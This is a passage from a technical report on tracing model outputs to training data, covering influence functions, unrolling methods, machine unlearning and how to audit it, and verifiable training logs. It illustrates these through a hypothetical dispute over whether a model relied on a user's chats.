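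MAGIC does much better on this measure than the approximations. A training run is a long chain of arithmetic, so one can calculate how changing each example's weight would change the final output. MAGIC works backwards from the last training step to the first, adding up each example's effect through every step that used it. Methods of this type, called unrolling methods, do not assume that training reached a minimum and do not need a Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom report that with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

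Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to share that compute among 500 queries on a small language model. With 100 backward passes instead of 500, the score fell from 0.995 to 0.55. MAGIC is more practical for a dispute over one output, which may need only one query, than for everyday debugging. But even one query would take several times as much compute as a frontier model's main training run. The published tests on language models attribute outputs only to fine-tuning data. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects. One workaround is to begin from a partly trained model, but the analysis then omits everything the model learned before that point.

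A high linear datamodeling score is also less reassuring than it looks for someone who contributed several related documents, because it hardly tests whether a method can predict the effect of removing the whole group. A random 1% of the data includes all of five particular documents only about once in ten billion draws.

### Text matching

Searching for training passages that resemble an output takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds long word-for-word overlaps between an answer and the training data. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, weighting rare words more heavily.

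These tools measure similarity. A match in OLMoTrace shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have produced them without that document. BM25 does not use the model, so a document would get the same score even if the developer had deleted it before training.

A high influence score does not prove that a text $z$ was in the training data, so membership needs separate evidence. The influence formula depends on $z$ only through its gradient at the final parameters, which anyone with the weights can compute even for a text the model never trained on. For such a text, the score estimates the effect of adding it to the training data.

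### Models trained with and without a property

Published influence studies of large models mostly assumed that the top-ranked examples were relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked this by training pairs of models. They chose a property, either a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on all the sentences and the other only on sentences without that property. They kept the test items that only the full model got right, since the removed sentences had apparently made the difference. For these items, they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

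The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, or on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The grammar tests used sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. This comparison gives the methods an advantage they would lack when tracing a real output, which has no matching incorrect version. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not work well for two of the four grammatical patterns.

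Filtering had clear effects on grammar. Without sentences containing words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative, the largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. On average, sentences with the target property also had more influence than other sentences in most of the tests. The top ten were much less consistent:

| Property | Top-ten sentences that had it, at best |
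|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 51% |
| Words that need a negative | 51% |
| Reflexives ("himself") | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 beat all three on reflexives, where its top ten examples all had the pattern, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts.

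Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", "the boy hurt his knee" could provide partial support. For factual queries, Sindlinger and colleagues classified the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model. Only 19% of these sentences named both entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% named just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to how they scaled the gradients, which gives extra weight to a single mention in a very short sentence.

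Sentences that name only one of the two entities may still have contributed to an answer. A model could learn to favour Paris as an answer from thousands of passages that never call it a capital. Results from the filtered models suggest that this happens. Removing the sentences that named both entities, and for rarer entities also those that named only one, cut accuracy on facts by only 3.7 points in the openly licensed corpus and 3.2 points in Wikipedia.

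These small net drops combine larger losses with some gains. The full models got 18.8% of 601 facts right in the first corpus and 20.5% of 3,221 in the second, or about 113 and 660 facts. The filtered models lost 52 (46%) and 261 (40%) of these, but gained some facts that the full models had got wrong. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw could make a model less likely to name it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Because each model was trained only once, some of the losses and gains may be due to chance.

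The model therefore still produced more than half of the known facts after retraining without the sentences that most directly supported them. For such a fact, a developer could truthfully say that the model would have given the same answer without those sentences. The answer would still have depended on other text, which a search for the fact would miss. The filter may also have missed sentences that used unusual names for the entities. The other facts are more troubling for anyone who relies on a ranking, because retraining indicated that the removed sentences mattered as a group, yet at least 65% of the top ten were other sentences. An author whose page is missing from such a list learns very little about whether the model relied on it.

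Results may not be much better for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Laura Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### Sources that rank near the bottom

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many true sources these methods miss. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts, so that only their documents could have supplied the answers. In one set of experiments, they taught the model the outputs of 50 made-up functions. With one document per function, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per function, fewer than 10% of the true sources were in its top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were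 70% and 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the question's format, TRAK found almost none of the true sources.

In another experiment, a document that taught the model the correct rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. The cause lies in the ordinary loss $-\log p$, whose gradient for a token with probability $p$ is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

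As the model becomes certain of a token, the factor $1-p$ approaches zero. At a probability of 0.99, it shrinks the gradient a hundredfold. The tokens that a model has learned best therefore contribute least to a document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. A document could score low because the model had learned its content thoroughly.

Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Without the factor, the document in 1,499th place moved up to 12th. On an existing benchmark of facts, retraining without TRAK's top-ranked documents cut accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the new ones. The tests cover only one-token answers from models fine-tuned on a single task. BM25 also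 did well in their experiments with invented facts, because the questions and the source documents shared distinctive words.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Influence estimates can also disagree with retraining because they measure something different. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the disagreement to five causes, three of which account for most of it. First, the formula describes adjusting the finished model, whereas true removal means training again from the start. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to their values in the finished model. Third, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining can change a model simply by training it for longer. The other two causes, the straight-line approximation and errors in computing the inverse, had small effects.

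Bae and colleagues then identified a quantity that influence functions do approximate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s) - \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\right]$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, with $D_i$ measuring the change on example $i$. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third penalises movement of the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes the finished model after an adjustment that makes it worse on $z$ and changes as little else as possible.

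On a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of $-0.55$ with the results of retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people had assumed, and that the answer is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies this interpretation to language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

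This defence works for debugging, but it does not help a developer who claims that an output would have been the same without a record. That claim is about a model that never trained on the record, whereas the PBRF starts from a model that did and holds its other predictions in place. If an early document shaped how the model learned from later ones, its effects on that later learning would largely remain. Any other copies of the record would also hold the relevant predictions steady, so the estimated effect of any one copy would be small.

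### Scores that change between training runs

A training example's influence score can be high in one training run and low in another. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. An image scored high when it came first and much lower when it came second. A developer who computed scores for only one run might therefore conclude that a document had little influence, even though it would have scored high in another.

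Panda and colleagues respond by treating influence as a hypothesis test. Imagine training many models with a set of examples $S$ and many without it, and plotting some measurement of the output for each group. $S$ is influential to the extent that an observer could tell the groups apart. If $\alpha$ is the rate of wrongly reporting that $S$ was absent and $\beta$ the rate of wrongly reporting that it was present, then

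$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The value $\mu$ is the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations. With $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, an observer would correctly detect the absence of $S$ only 26% of the time. This definition suits claims of non-reliance, because it compares the effect of the data with the variation that training produces anyway.

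The algorithm, f-INE, follows a single training run instead of training those many models. It repeatedly compares the query's gradient with those of random batches, some with $S$ added and some without, and calculates $\mu$ from the two sets of similarities. This is computationally feasible, but every model state it examines comes from a run that trained on $S$ throughout. It also returns the largest $\mu$ over all the thresholds it tries, so the result does not have the error rates of a test fixed in advance.

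Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to the data for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. f-INE ranked just over 60% of them in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method that averages gradient similarities. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's between three runs. One subtly biased story scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. Still, f-INE left nearly 40% of the biased instructions outside the top fifth, although the instructions together had clearly changed the model's answers.

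### Groups of documents

Most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a group of training documents by adding up their scores. This fails when documents can substitute for each other. Two copies of one fact can each correctly score zero, even though removing both could change the output.

Methods that follow the training run can partly avoid this because they credit a document when it lowers the loss, even if another document would have lowered it later. The order of training then affects which document gets the credit, as it did with the two images of the digit 1.

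The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Bae and colleagues found that its error rose sharply with the share removed. Chen and colleagues found that MAGIC's score on an image classifier fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. On their small language model the score stayed above 0.99, but the removed examples were random, and so much less likely to substitute for each other than an author's drafts, chats and abstracts on one subject.

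### The evidential value of a score

The experiment with 50 invented functions gives a rough estimate of how much a ranking should change an observer's belief that a document is a source. Each function had 50 documents, for a total of 2,500. EK-FAC's top 50 contained 45% of a function's true sources and about 1% of the other documents. If an observer initially gave a document a 50% chance of being a source, finding it in the top 50 would raise that to 98%, and finding it outside would lower it to 36%. TRAK's top 50 contained 10% of the sources, so the same observer would move to 84% or 48%.

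These figures are about which documents the model learned a fact from. They do not show that removing any one document would have changed the answer, since the model also learned the fact from the other 49.

A high score also does not establish that removing an example would change the model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted or double-weighted 2.5% of the data, chosen by score, and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. But when they kept the same instructions and rewrote the responses, the models' behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote random examples.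 The scores were useful for finding examples whose content could change the model, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a document. If Anthropic found that the Copenhagen team's chats were in a fine-tuning set and scored high for an answer about the repeat array, it could retrain that stage several times with and without all of the team's material, and compare how often the answer appeared. If the chats scored low, it would still need to run the experiment, because a low score could result from duplicate descriptions of the array, the order of training, or the model having learned the chats too well.

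## Checking that a model has unlearned data

Developers sometimes have to remove data from a model they have already trained, for example because a user withdraws consent or a regulator orders a deletion. Machine unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those data. The developer can then claim that the model's future outputs do not rely on the data, but cannot claim this about earlier outputs. If Anthropic had trained Claude on Mestre's chats, removing them now would not change whether the agents' finding in September depended on them.

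### Exact and approximate unlearning

The most direct way to unlearn a set of records is to delete them from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning, because the deleted records play no part in producing the new model.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all the models. Each model also trains on its shard in slices, and the developer saves a copy after each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the record appeared.

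How much retraining sharding saves depends on where the records are. If the developer scattered a user's 300 chats at random over 20 shards, every shard almost certainly contains some of them, and all 20 models need retraining. Keeping each user's data in one shard avoids this. Sharding also reduces quality, since no single model learns from all the data.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. The developer can train it further on the retained data, take steps that raise the loss on the forgotten records (gradient ascent), or use an influence function to estimate how the parameters would have differed without those records. Another method logs the update from every batch and later subtracts the updates that involved the forgotten records. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that those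 records still helped produce the final model, because each later update depended on parameters that the subtracted updates had changed.

The formal standard for both kinds is retraining. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the data, $S$ the records to forget and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Because training is random, the standard compares probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if $U(A(D),D,S)$ has the same distribution as $A(D\setminus S)$. It is approximate, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set $B$ of possible models

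$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,S)\in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in B]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. When $\delta=0$, nothing that anyone observes about the model can have a likelihood ratio above $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best possible test moves an observer from 50% to at most 52.5%. With $\varepsilon=5$, it could move the same observer to 99.3%.

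### Three things a deletion claim can mean

A developer who reports having deleted a record may mean that the record no longer influences the model, that the information in it is gone, or that the model no longer states that information. Suppose the training data contained a hospital's record of a patient's diagnosis and also a newspaper interview in which the patient mentioned it:

| What the developer does | Record's influence gone? | Diagnosis gone from the model? | Model stops stating it? |
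|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains without the record but keeps the interview | Yes | No | No |
| Blocks answers about the patient | No | No | Yes |
| Erases the diagnosis from the weights but leaves the record's other effects | No | Yes | Yes |

Retraining without the deleted data is the standard only for removing that data's influence. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data. The new model may still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because it can generalise from the rest of the data. Similarly, the model that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained without certain sequences could still complete many of them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues also argue that removing a general concept can't be made a precise task, because there is no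 fixed list of records to delete.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) formally defines the second meaning. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if a different answer would not have predictably changed the weights after unlearning. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ is zero, where $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after. In the first row of the table, the mutual information is well above zero because the interview contains the answer.

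### Accuracy on the forgotten data

The simplest check is to test the model on the material it should have forgotten. Its score should match that of a model retrained without the material, which is often far from zero. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), a model retrained without a random 30% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 82.6% of the deleted photographs and 83.0% of new ones, because the remaining photographs had taught it what the classes look like. Further training on the retained data, a common approximate method, left accuracy on the deleted photographs at 92.9%, so some of their influence remained. When the developer deletes whole classes, the retrained model scores zero on them.

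Knowing too little about the forgotten data is also a sign of failure, because it distinguishes the model from one retrained without that data. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares eight unlearning methods on facts about invented authors, with higher scores meaning less knowledge of the forgotten facts. A model that had never trained on those facts scored 0.31, while one treated with the most aggressive method scored 0.97. That method had almost the worst possible privacy score, because the model's unnatural ignorance of the facts revealed that the developer had tried to remove them.

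The result also depends on how the tester measures knowledge. To find out which measures work, the OpenUnlearning researchers trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on 400 of these facts, in varied formats, and 30 versions without them. Counting the words that a model's answer shared with the correct one separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79, while comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers raised this to 0.95. The researchers also cite work in which rephrasing the questions raised scores on supposedly forgotten material tenfold. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model can stop giving the forgotten output while the information remains recoverable from its internal activity. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 measures on a similar set of 60 models, and the best one overall uses that internal activity.

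Most of these tests involve facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. *Hubble* (2025) provides a harder test, using models with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, with or without planted texts. The researchers tried three methods to make a model forget half of the planted texts it had seen 256 times and keep the other half. No method brought the texts to be forgotten to the level of the model trained without planted texts while leaving everything else intact, and all three damaged the model's knowledge of the similar texts it was supposed to keep.

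### Membership tests against a retrained model

A membership test can look for traces of data that accuracy measurements miss, but a negative result after deletion is informative only if the test would have been positive before. In the Hubble model, the best of four standard tests had an AUC of 0.545 on book passages that appeared once in training and 0.996 on passages that appeared 64 times. These tests would therefore usually suggest that a passage that appeared once had been deleted, even if the developer had done nothing to remove it.

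Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, describe a much stronger test for someone who can run the whole unlearning procedure repeatedly:

1. Pick half of the candidate records at random, train a model on them together with the retained data, and then unlearn them.
2. Score every candidate with a test like LiRA, using 50 earlier runs of the same procedure to learn what scores to expect.
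3. Guess which candidates the model trained on, and skip the uncertain ones.
4. Repeat the process, and convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that holds with 95% confidence.

They applied it to a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. The bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for further training on the retained data. After the further training, the model recognised 59% of the forgotten photographs and 53% of new ones, so accuracy alone only weakly indicated the problem.

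These bounds are for a whole group of photographs. Each run applied unlearning to about 2,250 of them, so a total $\varepsilon$ of 80 could come from an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.04 for each, which would reveal almost nothing about any single photograph. The result refutes a claim to have unlearned the group, but the owner of one photograph could not use it as evidence that the model retains a trace of that photograph. The bounds also depend on the task, and gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17 for a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

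Some approximate methods have a mathematical proof that $\varepsilon$ is small. Two of these passed the audit, with bounds at or near zero. For one of them, the bound stayed there even when the researchers chose settings that guaranteed only $\varepsilon \le 100{,}000$, which is no protection. Either the method works far better than its guarantee or the audit underestimates $\varepsilon$. On simpler problems, where theory and measurement should agree more closely, methods with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 100 gave measured bounds between about 1 and 11. A low bound is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

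A third method has a proof that assumes the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. The proof is correct, but the loss of a neural network, the kind of model most people would want to use the method on, is not convex. On a neural network, the audit gave a bound of 142.5, the highest of all, though someone who read only that the method was "certified" would have expected a low one.

Ordinary membership tests also give unstable results after unlearning. In the OpenUnlearning comparison, a test based on loss distinguished models trained on the facts from models trained without them well, with an AUC of 0.93. But its results often changed when the researchers rounded an unlearned model's weights to four bits to save memory. Rounding cannot restore facts a model has forgotten, so the test must have missed some that were still in the model before rounding.

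### Planted examples

A data owner who cannot retrain the model can plant marked examples before training. For an image classifier, the owner adds a small pattern to some pictures and gives them a wrong label, so that a model trained on them will give this label to any picture with the pattern. The owner checks that the trained model does this, asks the provider to delete the pictures, and then checks whether the model still does it.

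This is a statistical test with known error rates. Suppose a model that trained on the marked pictures gives the planted label 90% of the time, and one that did not gives it 10% of the time. The owner tries ten pictures and accepts the claim of deletion if fewer than five get the planted label. If the answers are independent, the owner will wrongly reject a true claim 0.16% of the time and wrongly accept a false one 0.015% of the time. A pass is very strong evidence that the planted examples no longer affect the model, provided the operator did not interfere with the test.

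The evidence covers only the planted examples. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) notes that owners have to prepare these before training, so a person who planted none cannot use this method when asking for deletion years later. The marks can also fade when the provider fine-tunes the model or prunes it (removes some of its weights), and a faded mark looks like a successful deletion. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the owner request deletion of one set of examples and test the model on another. The first set changes how the model classifies the second, so the provider cannot tell from the request which examples the owner will test.

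For a language model, the data's owner could plant a canary, a unique string added to the data so that its influence on the model can be tested. The canary's disappearance after deletion is evidence of unlearning only if it was detectable before. Wei and colleagues found with BLOOM that detecting a canary in a large model requires many copies of it in the training data.

### Relearning

Information may remain in a model's weights even when it no longer appears in the model's outputs. To test for this, researchers train the model a little further and check whether the information reappears.

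Deeb and Roger designed their version so that the extra training could not teach the answers. They collected facts where knowing some does not help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five groups of 157 questions. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the model's accuracy on facts from its original training returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Most of the information had therefore still been in the weights.

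The researchers also tested invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy from before unlearning. Guessing on the four-option questions would recover at least 25%. Testing unlearning on recently fine-tuned facts can therefore make it look more effective than it would be on a large model's original training data.

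Those results are from 2024, and some newer methods resist relearning better. In an experiment in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. With a rival method meant to prevent relearning, accuracy after relearning rose to 58%. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also slows relearning compared with three common methods, but its models still relearn faster than a model retrained without the forgotten data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows why the test is worth running. Two unlearned models had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts, but one recovered more after retraining.

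Recovery does not prove that information remained, because a model that never had it may also learn it quickly. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) retrained a classifier from scratch without one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so it scored 0% on that class. After an existing relearning procedure, its accuracy on the class ranged from 20% to 89%, with a median of 66%. Reaching 70% after the same procedure would therefore be almost no evidence that an unlearned model had kept anything.

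It is useful to compare how much an unlearned model recovers with how much a model retrained without the forgotten facts learns. OpenUnlearning took unlearned models that had passed a given check, trained both kinds of model on the forgotten facts, and divided the retrained model's gain by the unlearned model's gain. A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model had no advantage in relearning the facts. For models that had passed the word-overlap check, the ratio averaged 0.48, so they typically regained the facts about twice as fast as a model that had never known them.

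*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even fine-tuning on harmless data, separate from the forgotten material, can bring that material back. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), the same line of work attributes this to similar sentence structures in the new data and the forgotten material. A developer who unlearns a record and later fine-tunes the model for another purpose may therefore undo the unlearning by accident, so any certificate should specify which version of the model the developer tested.

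A relearning test can also miss information that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that their method reverses a general tendency to withhold facts, so it might fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network. Even when the test recovers information, it cannot show where the information came from. If the patient's diagnosis returns after brief retraining, the model may have learned it from the hospital's record or from the interview.

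### Procedure or weights

Thudi and colleagues argue that no examination of a finished model can prove unlearning. Approximate unlearning aims for parameters that training without the forgotten record could have produced, but training on different data can produce the same parameters. For example, the one-parameter model from earlier, which always predicts the mean of its data, predicts 4 whether it is trained on 2, 4 and 6 or only on 2 and 6. Nobody can tell from its parameter whether the training data included the 4. A developer who has to make the model forget the 4 can therefore leave it unchanged and truthfully report that retraining without the 4 would give the same parameter.

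Training a neural network with or without particular examples can produce almost the same model, because each update is an average over a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues prove that with large enough batches and enough other data, a developer can find substitute batches without those examples that reproduce every training step to within a small error. A developer could also write these substitutes into the training log, a practice called data forging, so neither the model's parameters nor the log proves unlearning. They conclude that the only claim an auditor could check is that the developer ran a particular unlearning procedure. Even a method with a mathematical guarantee needs this check, because the guarantee applies only if the developer used the method.

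One answer to this argument is that a model's weights can still be strong evidence that data was not deleted. If a canary still has the lowest loss of 1,000 candidates after the supposed deletion, retraining without it would have produced this result only one time in 1,000. Some training run without the canary could lead to these weights, but that does not make such a run likely. Tests on a finished model can therefore refute a claim of unlearning, although they cannot prove one.

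The formal standard also avoids part of the problem because it describes a procedure, comparing distributions over many runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore run the procedure repeatedly instead of examining one model. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could choose batches that reproduce the whole distribution, and that only restrictions on how developers train can prevent this. An auditor who runs the procedure can impose such restrictions, but a user who sees only the final model cannot.

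*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that an auditor generally can't verify a comparison with a retrained model, and proposes testing instead whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed. It also proves that a model which meets this condition and remains useful is close to a retrained one. The test is better suited to checking the removal of particular information than the removal of a particular record.

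Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call that forging strategy unrealistic. They also describe later proposals to verify each step with trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs. These proposals check the procedure, so they are consistent with the conclusion of Thudi and colleagues even if the original attack was impractical.

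Approximate unlearning can still be meaningful, despite the claim that it is not. If retraining without a record would give the same weights, the model's outputs do not depend counterfactually on that record, which is what many people who ask for deletion want. It would not satisfy someone who objects to the record having been used at all.

### What a certificate supports

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a procedure together with a certificate that the procedure works, and argues that test results alone are not enough for a certificate when the data are private. If the developer is honest and competent, the value of the certificate depends on the procedure:

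| Procedure | What an honest certificate supports |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, or SISA | The listed records do not influence this version of the model |
| Approximate method with a proof that applies to this model | Their influence is within the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ |
| Approximate method with test results only | The model passed those tests |

Even the first row covers only the records on the list. If the developer searched for exact copies and missed a paraphrase, the certificate is accurate but the paraphrase still influences the model. None of the rows shows that the information is gone. Showing that would require a separate search for other sources of the information and a relearning test with a retrained model for comparison.

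A certificate supports much less if the developer might be dishonest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a dishonest developer can pass existing kinds of checks while keeping information from the data it claims to have deleted. If honest and dishonest developers would both pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1, so the certificate adds almost nothing to the developer's own claim. A failed check is still strong evidence against the developer. A pass is informative only if someone independent controls or verifies the procedure, including which data went into it.

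Suppose Anthropic found Mestre's chats in Claude's training data and retrained the model without them, under an outside auditor's supervision. The certificate could assure him that the new version did not depend on the listed chats. The new version might still describe the repeat array, because the array is in the DNA sequences and Anthropic has published the finding. The retraining would also give Anthropic one of the runs it needs to test whether the September finding depended on the chats.

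## Training records, replay and cryptographic proofs

A developer who keeps a complete record of training can search it to find out whether a text was in the data, even if the model saw the text only once. It is harder to convince other people that the record is complete and true. Researchers have proposed that the developer log every batch of data and every intermediate state of the model, and publish a commitment to the log, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint that lets others detect any later change. A verifier can then recompute parts of the training and compare the results with the log.

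Recomputing works because each training step is a calculation with a definite answer. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters before step $i$, $d_i$ the batch, and $s_i$ the optimizer state, which holds running averages that many training methods use to size each update. The training program $f$ then computes

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

If the log lists a batch that the developer did not use, recomputing the step should give different parameters from the ones in the log.

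### Proof-of-learning and proof of training data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer keeps a log of the sequence of model states and data batches. A verifier loads a saved state, repeats the next training step, and accepts it if the result is within a small distance of the state in the log. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the log is a complete account of the data only if the starting parameters were random. Otherwise the trainer could have started from a model that had already learned from other data.

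A model with 2 billion parameters needs about 24 GB for its parameters and two running averages at 4 bytes per number, so saving its state at every one of 100,000 steps would take 2.4 million GB. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a proof of training data that needs fewer saved states. A language model briefly fits a batch unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether a saved state has a low loss on the batches that the log places just before it.

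That check can detect a batch that the trainer listed but did not use. It is much worse at detecting data that the trainer used but did not list, because the listed batches still look recent. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the check did not reliably detect such additions. This is a serious weakness when verifying claims of non-reliance, because a developer who denies using a record is claiming that nothing is missing from the log.

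### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma designed a system that records every step without saving every state. A program running beside the training software does the following:

1. Before each step, it records hashes of the batch. A hash is a short number computed from a text, so the same text always gives the same number.
2. It records fingerprints of the parameters and the optimizer state before and after the step.
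3. It signs each record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it discards after one use. Changing an old record would break the chain from that point on.
4. Once the fingerprints are in the chain, a random draw decides whether to check the step. If so, the program runs the step again and compares the results.
5. Anyone with the finished certificate can hash a text and search for it among the batch hashes.

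The steps that the program will check are drawn at random after the trainer has committed to the result, so the trainer cannot know in advance which steps it must carry out honestly.

For the parameter fingerprint, the program multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the products. Suppose a row of the matrix contains the weights 3, 0 and 6, and the only direction is $(2/3, 2/3, 1/3)$. The product is $2 + 0 + 2 = 4$. Changing any single weight changes this number, but raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves it at 4. A change can therefore go undetected only if it alters at least two weights in the same row and their effects on the product cancel. With $l$ random directions, it has to alter at least $l+1$ weights in the same row.

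The searchable batch hashes cover every run of $L$ consecutive tokens. If the tokens in a run have the code numbers $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the hash is

$$H = t_1 a^{L-1} + t_2 a^{L-2} + \dots + t_L \pmod p$$

for a fixed base $a$ and a large prime $p$. Two different runs can occasionally have the same hash, so a match may be a coincidence. A failed search leaves no such doubt. If the log is complete and the trainer used the same tokens, the run was not in the data. Mestre could search a certificate of this kind for his own chats without showing them to Anthropic or seeing anyone else's data.

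Tests of the system used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and replayed about 1% of steps. For the largest model, which had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two processors, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Reading the certificate takes time proportional to the length of the run, but the verifier doesn't have to hold the whole certificate in memory.

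### The chance of catching a false step

Random replay is good at catching widespread cheating and poor at catching a single false step. If the program replays each step with probability $p$, and a replay always exposes a false step, then $k$ false steps all escape with probability

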